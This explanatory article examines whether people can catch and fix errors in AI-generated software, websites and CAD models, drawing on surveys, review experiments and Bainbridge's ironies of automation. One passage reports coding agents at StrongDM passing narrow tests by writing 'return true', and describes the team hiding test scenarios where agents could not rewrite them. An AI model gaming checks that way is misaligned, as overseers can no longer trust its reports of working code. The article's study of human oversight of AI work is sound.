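# Human expertise as a fallback for AI failures: can workers verify and repair AI-generated software, websites and designs?

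## What does it mean for people to be the fallback for AI-built work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write computer programs, build websites and produce models of physical parts for people to use. Each of these products is an artefact. If an artefact is wrong and the AI has not corrected it, a person has to take over, and that person is the fallback. Many engineers and companies treat the fallback as a safeguard because they assume that someone with the skill to do the work can also see when it has gone wrong and fix it. Finding and fixing errors takes several abilities that one person does not always have, and the need can arise at any point from the first request to a failure months later.

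### How AI produces code, websites and CAD models

According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, programmers from 2023 to 2025 asked chatbots for short snippets of code and copied them into their editors. Coding agents followed. These AI systems read a product's code base (all of its program text), edit it, run tools and submit changes. Today's agents can work for hours and delegate parts of the job to other agents.

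The work starts with a request containing the specification, a statement of what the artefact must do. Specifications are often a few sentences long and leave much unsaid. A developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, who had used three agent tools for some months, reported in *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) that the agents frequently jumped to wrong conclusions when the request lacked detail. Catching this took attention more than programming experience. Today's tools are much stronger than those of early 2025, but their requests can still leave out requirements that nobody wrote down.

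The agent then submits its change as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base. In code review, a person or program examines the change before it is merged into the code base and approves, questions or rejects it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Most projects also have a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare the results with what is expected. Agents can run these tests and try to fix whatever fails, so the work has often already passed when a person first sees it. Code review and testing are both forms of verification, which means checking that an artefact meets its stated requirements.

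Once a change is released to users, engineers can reverse it if it causes problems, which they call a rollback. Otherwise the error stays in place until a customer complains or a service goes down, and someone must then find the cause while the damage continues. AI may do that work too. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer had Claude investigate, and in about two hours it isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. As the fallback, people are therefore left with the errors that agents, tests and automated reviewers have all missed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of leftover work in industrial automation in 1983.

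A website made by someone who does not program goes through fewer steps. The owner of a small shop, for example, describes the site in ordinary language, an AI builder generates it, and the owner clicks through a preview and publishes. Often there is no pull request and no second reviewer. The owner reviews the site by looking at its pages, and cannot read the test suite if the builder has produced one.

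In computer-aided design (CAD), engineers describe a part as a 3D model. The model is often parametric, meaning that it is built from dimensions and operations they can change and rebuild, such as drawing a rectangle, making it 5 millimetres thick and cutting two holes 40 millimetres apart. An AI system can generate those operations from a description or a drawing. The engineer then checks the result by inspecting shapes and dimensions, running a simulation or making a prototype. A picture of the part may not show a fault in its solid validity (whether the surfaces enclose a physically possible body) or its editability (whether the model rebuilds correctly, with its required relationships intact, after someone changes a dimension). Engineers release a model by sending it to a workshop, and they cannot undo the machining afterwards.

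### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Suppose an online shop sells a coat for $100. A sale takes 20% off, and a voucher takes $10 off. The shop's rule is to apply the percentage first, so a customer with both offers should pay $70 ($80 after the sale, then $10 less). An AI agent has written the checkout to apply the voucher first, so the customer pays $72 ($90 after the voucher, then 20% less). The checkout still charges the right price when a customer has only one of the offers.

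Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Here it requires knowing the shop's rule and thinking to try both offers at once, but not reading code. The shop's owner could do it with a calculator, while an excellent programmer who had never heard the rule would find $72 plausible.

Diagnosis, finding the cause, needs different knowledge. A wrong total could come from the order of the two steps, a rounding error, or an old sale percentage that the checkout has stored. Someone has to follow the calculation through the program and rule out the alternatives. If the sale rate is *r* and the voucher is worth *v*, taking the voucher off first overcharges the customer by *r* × *v*, here 20% of $10, or $2, whatever the coat costs. When only one offer applies, *r* × *v* is zero, so checking the offers one at a time doesn't reveal the error. Provenance, the record of who or what produced an artefact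 and how, would also help, because it could show whether a colleague chose this order on purpose or the agent filled a gap in the request. That record is often missing because, as *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) points out, developers frequently don't mark which parts of their code an AI generated.

Repair means correcting the fault without breaking anything else. A hurried fix would subtract $2 whenever both offers apply. Every price in the shop would then be right until the sale went to 30%, when the overcharge would become $3 and the fix would still subtract only $2. The Thoughtworks developer saw an agent make a similar repair when a build ran out of memory. It raised the memory limit without asking why the build needed so much. The proper correction is to swap the two steps, but even that can do harm. If the refund page recalculates prices instead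 of looking up what the customer paid, anyone who returns a coat bought for $72 will get only $70 back. To avoid that, the person making the repair has to know the rest of the shop's code as well as the pricing rule and the faulty lines.

### How errors show themselves

Gao and colleagues sort bugs by what is technically wrong with the code. The 2026 revision of their survey covers 126 peer-reviewed studies, of which 83% report functional bugs (the program does the wrong thing), 59% stability bugs (it is unreliable, slow or hard to maintain) and 48% syntax bugs (it breaks the rules of the programming language). Because these are shares of studies, they reflect what researchers looked for and don't measure how often each type of bug occurs. For the person acting as fallback, it is more useful to sort errors by how they are discovered.

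Some errors stop the program. In one of the survey's examples, code from GPT-4 lacks a closing bracket, so the computer cannot run it and reports the line. Code that calls a function the model has invented, a form of what researchers call hallucination, also fails when the program reaches the call. Anyone can notice that a checkout page will not load, and the error message helps them begin to diagnose the problem.

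Other errors are visible on screen, such as a negative total or a "buy" button that covers the price. Anyone who opens the page can notice them, but finding the cause may require someone who can read the code.

A third group of errors appears only in rare conditions. The discount error is one example. Another is in a function from the survey that checks whether the labels in a list are all lower case or all upper case. The function works on text labels but crashes when a label is a number. Such errors stay hidden until somebody thinks of the condition or a customer encounters it.

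Finally, the specification may be wrong. Suppose the shop's owner never said in which order the offers apply, or wrote the order down backwards. The customer still pays $72, but the program no longer violates its specification. Only someone who knows what the shop meant to charge can spot the mistake, because comparing the program with the specification won't reveal it. Tests offer little protection if the agent wrote them from the same request, since it may well have entered $72 as the correct answer. Gao and colleagues cite research on tests that pass while the program is wrong, but only 9% of the studies they reviewed report bugs in test code.

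Maintainability problems fit none of these groups, because the program behaves correctly. For example, the agent may have copied the discount calculation into the basket, the checkout and the confirmation e-mail, so a later repair to one copy leaves the other two wrong. The Thoughtworks developer called these problems the most insidious because teams may discover them only weeks or months later, and found that more than twenty years of experience mattered most in dealing with them.

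Less is known about how hard each kind is for people to deal with. In a questionnaire described in the survey, 34 practitioners and researchers judged most bug patterns in AI-generated code easy to identify, with syntax bugs the easiest. They had trouble diagnosing misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases (unusual inputs that the code does not handle). Misunderstandings were also the hardest to fix, requiring a new prompt or extensive manual work. The sample is small, and respondents could rate only the bugs they had noticed, so the results probably understate how hard bugs are to deal with.

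The mix of errors also seems to be changing. Across successive GPT models, Gao and colleagues found that low-level bugs declined and errors of logic and meaning became more prominent. They urge caution because researchers have studied some models far more than others. GPT models appear in 85% of the studies and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in only one, so there is little evidence on current agents. If the trend continues, people will increasingly be left with errors that produce no error message.

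### Accepting and rejecting AI work

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. Over-acceptance, which some papers call over-compliance, is approving work that is wrong, as when a reviewer merges the checkout that wrongly charges $72. Under-acceptance is rejecting work that is right, as when a reviewer who misremembers the rule sends back a checkout that correctly charges $70. Measuring only one is misleading, since a reviewer who rejects everything never over-accepts.

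Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough, is one cause of over-acceptance. For example, after twenty good changes from an agent, a reviewer might skim the twenty-first, which contains the discount.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts is well calibrated if ninety are right and overconfident if only sixty are. But a well-calibrated reviewer can still be a poor fallback. If one change in fifty is wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them, 98% sure each time, is perfectly calibrated and catches nothing. To catch errors, a reviewer needs to be less confident about faulty changes than about correct ones.

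General wariness of AI output is not enough, because a developer can distrust AI tools and still misjudge a particular change, as can one who trusts them. In the 2025 Stack Overflow developer survey, which Gao and colleagues cite, 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, and more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%).

### How much code AI writes

The best-known figures come from companies that sell the tools. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in April in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved all of the AI-generated code. The share in 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its code base as of May, up from low single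 digits before February 2025.

Newer figures are higher and harder to interpret. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code base in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution", and Anthropic concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The June figure is clearer because it counts only lines merged to production. It excludes the scripts and experimental code that the company's leaders included when they cited 90% or more at that time. Such differences in definition can change the figures substantially. When Anthropic's chief executive said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by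 AIs?*, estimated that the company-wide average was nearer 50% of merged lines.

Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that in October Pichai called his own 75% figure "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that he preferred to cite results from the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's newest AI system for such work, when code submissions rose 30% and rollbacks fell by a third. Four weeks is a short time, and a rollback happens only after somebody has detected an error, so the rollback count would miss undetected errors such as the coat at $72.

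Outside these companies the shares are lower, though the measurements are older. A study published in *Science* in January, cited by Fortune (2026), found that AI had written about 29% of US programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that estimate alongside Google's figure but notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

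When people are the fallback, the volume of code matters as much as AI's share of it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the filing that the average daily amount of code per Anthropic engineer was more than 45 times higher in the three months to September than in 2024. The engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing than writing. If they read every line, they would be reading more than 45 times as much code. Anthropic had already called human code review a bottleneck in June, when it put the increase at eightfold for a typical engineer. One employee said "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore" about days when everything breaks for no reason they can see.

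## Why should people still need to be able to find and correct the errors?

The case for keeping human expertise as a fallback rests on four premises:

1. AI systems will sometimes produce wrong output.
2. Automatic checks will miss some of the errors.
3. Someone must answer for the result.
4. Only a person with the relevant skill can step in once an error has got through.

If all four hold, anyone who relies on AI-built software, websites or designs has a reason to keep people who can find and correct errors, even if those people rarely build anything themselves.

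In the introduction to *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) rely on the last two premises. They compare programmers with factory workers who moved from manual labour to supervising robots. The workers' tasks changed, but they remained responsible for the product's quality and liable for errors. Shen and Tamkin add that human checks make AI-written code safer only if the engineers can understand code and identify what is wrong with it.

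Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defends the second premise in an interview with Woods (2026), *Why You Can’t Just Swap Humans for AI*. He expects AI to take over any task whose output is easy to check, perhaps within a few years, but thinks the output of most tasks is not easy to check. He compares checking AI work to proofreading. Someone who cannot proofread English would have trouble judging whether an English memo conveys its message.

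### Do the premises hold?

Almost everyone agrees that AI output will sometimes be wrong, but it is less clear how often people still have to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's own researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents carried out in the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figure isn't an error rate, because an intervention could be a correction or just a new instruction.

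OpenAI also reports evidence that people are needed less. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask colleagues for technical help, and several teams that used to hold help sessions saw attendance fall. Agents have apparently taken over some of the diagnosis that colleagues used to do.

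Evidence for the second premise, that automatic checks miss errors, comes from a company that wants to do without human review. StrongDM, which sells security software, has agents write and test its code and forbids people to write or review it. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, describes how the agents first got past narrow tests by writing "return true", an instruction that reports success whatever the input. His team then wrote scenarios describing how a customer would use the product and often stored them outside the code base, where agents could not rewrite them to fit the code. An AI model estimates how many of the test runs would satisfy the user. This makes cheating harder, but it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to describe, such as a customer using a voucher during a sale. McCarthy doesn't report how many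 faults remain.

Responsibility is harder to connect with skill. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) asks whether the three engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable if an agent-written part of StrongDM's product failed. Existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work. But a person can be responsible for a result without being able to read code. For example, the owner of the online shop owes the customer $2 even if she doesn't understand the checkout program.

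In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, similarly argues that companies already let automatic tests and scanners block releases without naming a person responsible for each result. He would still require human approval for regulated code, where a named person must bear legal accountability. Accountability is therefore a reason to have a competent person available, but it doesn't show that a person must read every change.

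The word "only" makes the fourth premise too strong. A calculator and the pricing rule are enough to detect the error in the $72 coat's price, and Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), published by the security company Trail of Bits, shows what a skilled person can still add. It was written by the developer of Vendetect, a tool that detects code copied from one project into another. When a user's copy of Vendetect crashed, the user asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, and submitted a long rewrite.

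Claude's rewrite of the function stopped the crash, but Vendetect now produced empty results and failed its tests. Vendetect's author had written the original function months earlier and at first found Claude's explanation plausible, but also knew that the function could never call itself more than a few times. After restoring the original code and debugging for some minutes, the author found that the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which Macs treat as the same name by default. The original function was correct, and Vendetect instead needed a clearer error message and a way to handle such files.

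This is one anecdote about models that are now almost a year old, and the tests exposed the bad repair without expertise. The author's knowledge mattered in finding the real cause, so the case supports a more modest premise, that for some errors a person who knows the artefact is the best available fallback. Whether such a person will be available and still in practice is a separate question.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

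In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder while removing the practice it requires. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

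Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

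Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the process. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those on manual control sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

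Watching an automated system is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the person cannot follow the calculations as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

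Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to shut themselves down where that is simple and cheap.

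Much of this carries over to software. A programmer who approves agents' changes for a year and then faces an outage has a hard problem, little recent practice and an out-of-date picture of the code. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to white-collar work in general, when agents do the tasks and a person monitors them. There is also some evidence that programmers may never develop the skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI.

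But programmers, unlike plant operators, can often roll back a release and then take their time. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Her argument therefore applies best to outages and to errors that nobody can undo, such as a flaw in a part that a workshop has already machined. For ordinary code review, the loss of knowledge matters more than the need for speed.

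### How many errors get through?

Even if AI becomes more reliable, people may have more errors to deal with. The number of faulty changes that a team releases is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of changes, *f* the share that are faulty and *c* the share of faulty changes that the team catches. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Changes | Faulty | Faults caught | Faults that ship |
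|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 8% (80) | 60% | 32 |
| More changes, weaker checking | 3,000 | 8% (240) | 45% | 132 |
| The same, with a better AI | 3,000 | 3% (90) | 45% | about 50 |

In the last row, the AI makes far fewer mistakes, and about 1.7% of changes ship with a fault, compared with 3.2% at the start. But the team still has about 50 faults to find and repair after release, up from 32. To get back to 32, the AI's fault rate before checking would have to fall to about 1.9%. Keeping up the quality of checking would help almost as much, since a team that still caught 60% of faults would be left with 36 at a fault rate of 3%.

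The result depends on how fast the fault rate falls compared with the growth in volume, and the catch rate may not fall at all. The calculation also counts every fault equally, whether it misplaces a button or loses a customer's data.

### "Nobody checks a compiler's output"

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions more or less directly, in assembly language, and some resisted higher-level languages such as C because they would have less control. Today hardly anyone reads what a compiler produces. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, quoted in *Read the code* (2026), expects manual review of AI-written code to disappear in the same way, because "these agents are the new compilers".

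Reliability alone is a weak reason to check AI code but not compiler output, although it is the reason usually given. Early compilers had reliability problems too, as O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out. If compilers' greater dependability were the only difference, programmers could stop reading AI code once the models were good enough.

A better reply is that a compiler has to preserve what the program does, and if it changes that unintentionally, it has a bug. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three gave the obvious answer. In Python the result can grow without limit, but in C, adding one to the largest number the type can hold has no defined result, so the program might wrap around to another number or crash. A faithful translation depends on what the original programmer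 expected to happen in that case, and the code doesn't record it.

Requests in ordinary language leave much more open, such as the order of the shop's two discounts. Making the agent repeatable wouldn't solve this, since it could still charge $72 every time. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article by a Thoughtworks developer, argues that a compiler starts from structured input, while a language model has to infer what the user wants. In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) adds that a production-ready compiler is the product of a software community as well as a piece of code.

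The compiler objection is strongest when the request is as exact as a program. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes an experimental programming language in which the programmer writes a formal specification and a language model writes the code, together with a proof that the code meets the specification. A conventional program checks the proof and returns any errors to the model until the work passes. People almost never need to read the resulting code. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on language models and compilers, finds that pairing a model with a deterministic checker has become a dominant strategy for ensuring correctness.

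If this approach spreads, people will need to read much less code, but a verifier cannot catch mistakes in the specification itself. The person acting as fallback would then need to be good at reading and writing specifications, which is a separate skill.

### Could AI checkers replace human ones?

Monperrus makes the most thorough case for replacing human reviewers. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working time reviewing code, but studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. An agent can take in the whole file, its history and the test suite, and does not get tired. Monperrus expects that people who must review everything agents write will become a bottleneck and end up approving changes because they look right, so that their review gives only an appearance of assurance.

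He proposes that independent agents review the code and that people read a summary and step in when the agents report uncertainty or the change is risky. The software engineer Philip Su goes further. According to The Software Leadership Workshop, he expects machines to become better than people at programming, as they already are at chess, so that human intervention will come to look like a risk. Su does not recommend abandoning review today.

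Neither argument shows how good AI checkers are. Monperrus presents no new experiment and lists comparing human and AI reviewers on the same known faults as future work. Existing tests give mixed results. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 proven security flaws in their own code, but in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of ten models separated wrong from correct changes well enough to serve as the check.

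Combining checkers seems an obvious answer, but how much it helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI checker misses 30% of faults and a person misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is larger:

P(both miss) = *pq* + *ρ* √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *p* and *q* are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.12 + 0.5 × √(0.21 × 0.24), or about 23%.

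Suppose the AI checker misses 30 of 100 faults, and the person catches 60 of the 100. If their misses are independent, the person catches 18 of the 30 faults that the AI missed. With the correlation of 0.5, the person catches only about 7 of them. In the worst case, the person misses everything that the AI misses, so adding the person catches no more faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same point about two AI systems, which together miss about as much as one of them alone when their errors are closely correlated.

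In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, hoping that they will not all make the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 24 of the programs failed at least once, and programs failed together significantly more often than would be expected by chance. People with similar training tend to misread a requirement in the same way.

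AI models can also share errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, for one problem, many AI-written programs used the same slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them. Better models may therefore share fewer simple errors, but this result is only weak evidence about difficult ones.

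A person may well have different blind spots from an AI, which is a reason to keep people among the checkers. But a person can also adopt the AI's blind spots. Vendetect's author briefly believed Claude's explanation, and a reviewer who knows only what the request says will overlook a missing pricing rule just as the agent did. The benefit comes from a reviewer who knows independently what the artefact should do.

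That benefit will shrink as AI checkers improve. If a checker misses only 3% of faults, adding a person who independently misses 40% can reduce this to 1.2% at best, and the person might do more harm than good by rejecting sound work. Su's prediction could come true for routine errors while people are still needed to catch wrong specifications. Monperrus makes a similar exception to his scheme, keeping human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. But an agent may have no sign that such a requirement exists, and then nothing would prompt it to report uncertainty and call a person.

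### Does needing an expert defeat the purpose?

Galois, a high-assurance software company, raises a different objection. Organisations often turn to AI because too much of their work depends on a few experts. If an expert then has to interpret the AI's output, this "defeats the purpose", according to Galois' *Can we digitally engineer expertise for the masses?* The organisation still depends on the same people, now to check the work instead of producing it, and has built that dependence into its new process. The undated essay seems to be from about 2023, but the problem has grown since then because agents now produce far more work for the experts to check.

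Whether the objection succeeds depends on the purpose of using AI. A company that wants to save labour clearly gains if an expert can check in one hour what would have taken ten hours to build. A company that wanted to manage without experts gains little, and is in trouble if its last expert leaves. The shop's owner, who chose an AI builder because she had no programmer to ask, also gains little.

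Both objections show that keeping experts as a fallback takes work, which people tend to leave out when they calculate what AI saves, but neither shows that the experts are unnecessary. Galois wants developers of safety-critical systems to define exactly what they need from the models and to pursue research that makes the output demonstrably correct, so that less depends on interpretation. In the interview with Woods, Solar-Lezama proposes reorganising the work so that AI does the tasks whose output is easy to check and people keep the design decisions. That reduces the checking but still requires experts.

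### Throwaway software

Finally, some software may not be worth repairing. If an agent can rebuild a program in minutes, its user can discard a faulty version and ask for another without learning what was wrong. This is sensible for a script that renames holiday photographs, provided the user has kept copies. Galois likewise accepts a lower standard where errors have minimal consequences.

If people generate a new version, they don't have to diagnose and repair the old one, but somebody still has to notice that it was wrong. A new version built from the same request may also repeat the mistake. And replacing a program doesn't undo what it has already done. For example, replacing a faulty checkout doesn't refund the customers it wrongly charged $72.

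Software meant to be temporary can also become permanent. Solar-Lezama warned in the interview with Woods that a team might not discover a bad design until a year later, when a new feature that should have been simple requires a complete rewrite. By then, other programs may rely on the software, and its data may exist only in its own format.

*I still care about the code* suggests basing the decision on how much damage an error would do, how likely it is and how likely someone is to notice it. Throwing the software away works when the damage is small and the failure obvious. Bainbridge similarly wrote that automatic shut-down is the straightforward solution for an industrial plant that can be stopped simply and cheaply, but an aircraft in the air has to be kept flying while someone works out what is wrong.

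## How often do people catch errors in AI-generated code, and do they know when they have missed some?

The calculation in the previous section was based on the assumption that a team catches 45% or 60% of faulty changes. Researchers can estimate the real share by giving people code with known faults and recording what they accept. A useful experiment also includes correct code, to measure how often people wrongly reject it, and records how sure they are of each answer. Few experiments on AI-written code do all of this, and most used models released in 2024 or earlier.

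### Complex code and AI labels

Code reviewers on sites such as GitHub can attach a suggested revision to a comment, which others accept or reject with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included such a revision. The code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Some revisions were right and others wrong, so the researchers could measure how often developers accepted wrong revisions and rejected right ones.

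Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, and the difference was statistically significant. Singh and colleagues had expected this because complex code is harder to review and leaves people less certain, so they may rely more on the suggestion. If so, human checking is weakest for the code that people find hardest to follow. The label had no statistically significant effect on developers' decisions for either simple or complex code, but this result is less conclusive because an experiment can miss a small effect.

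Another large experiment also found no effect of an AI label, although it measured opinions of the code rather than decisions to accept it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. The message with each piece stated whether its author had used AI and gave the author a junior or very senior title. Engineers rated the code and its author about the same whether or not the message said the author had used AI, but they rated identical code lower when the author was presented as junior.

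That may be because 97.8% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which the researchers did not highlight.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers compared ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs each engineer found. Some engineers left no comments on faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

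People can spend longer reviewing code when it is labelled as AI-generated. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code from two open-source projects. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in steps of similar length with or without the label, which suggests that they read labelled passages no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure who found them, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped participants catch errors.

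In surveys, developers describe themselves as more cautious than these experiments suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written ones less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts after reviewing a change, 44% said they would block it if it was written by AI, compared with 19% if it was written by a person.

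The survey covers whole pull requests, whereas the experiments used short pieces of code, so both could be accurate. People may also overestimate their own caution. Older experiments don't settle the matter. In one with 37 students, which used an automated repair tool that predates today's language models, reviewers accepted changes labelled as machine-generated slightly less often. In an eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students validated and repaired code differently when they knew an AI had written it.

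### How often people accept wrong AI output

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides some of the clearest figures. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true at that point in the program and raises an error if it isn't. In the shop's checkout, for example, an assertion could check that the total for a $100 coat with both discounts is $70. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of whole programs because there is less to read, but this only works if people can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

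The experiment had 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions that GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written for short functions. The researchers told them to assume that the function itself was correct and to decide whether the assertion described it properly. About half of the assertions were right. For every 100 assertions of each kind, the programmers' answers were as follows:

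| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right assertion | 74 | 26 (under-acceptance) |
| Wrong assertion | 51 (over-acceptance) | 49 |

These programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones. Rejecting at random would have produced equal shares, so they had some ability to tell right from wrong assertions. But they still missed about half of the errors, even though the functions were short enough to fit in an online survey.

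The programmers had the most trouble with a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, listing each element once. The wrong assertion kept any duplicates from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of programmers rejected this assertion, while 92% accepted the right one. The mistake appears only when a shared element occurs more than once in the first list, much like the shop's pricing error, which appears only when a customer uses both discounts.

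Programmers also took longer to reject a wrong assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one (97 seconds). Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more people to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases and were wrong in seven of them. They often worked through an example that would make the assertion fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they were less likely to do this when an assertion looked right at first.

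Half of the assertions in this experiment were wrong, but errors are usually rarer in practice. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 assertions were wrong and that programmers judged them as they did in the experiment. They would reject 49 of the wrong assertions and about 235 of the right ones, so only about one rejection in six would be justified. Reviewers whose objections are usually mistaken will probably object less, and they would then accept more of the wrong assertions too. Experiments with many errors may therefore overestimate how well people detect errors at work.

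Programmers also miss errors in written advice. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In a user study, the 12 participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. The chatbot dates from 2023, so the 52% error rate is weak evidence about current models. The 39% is more relevant because it measures how often people miss errors in articulate, detailed answers, although the group was small.

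Researchers can plant bugs in AI-written code to measure how well people detect errors, but the results depend on what other clues people have. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave programming exercises to 917 students at the University of Auckland. When GPT-4o-mini produced a correct program, the researchers' system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. Instructors had warned the students to expect mistakes, and failed tests showed them when a program was wrong. The study therefore shows how students react to a known fault, but not how often they would notice one without the tests.

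### How many errors do reviewers find in human-written code?

People also miss many errors in code that other people wrote. *What Do We Know about Defect Detection Methods?* (Runeson et al., 2006) surveyed earlier experiments and concluded that inspection typically finds only 25–50% of defects. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson et al., 2013), 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven.

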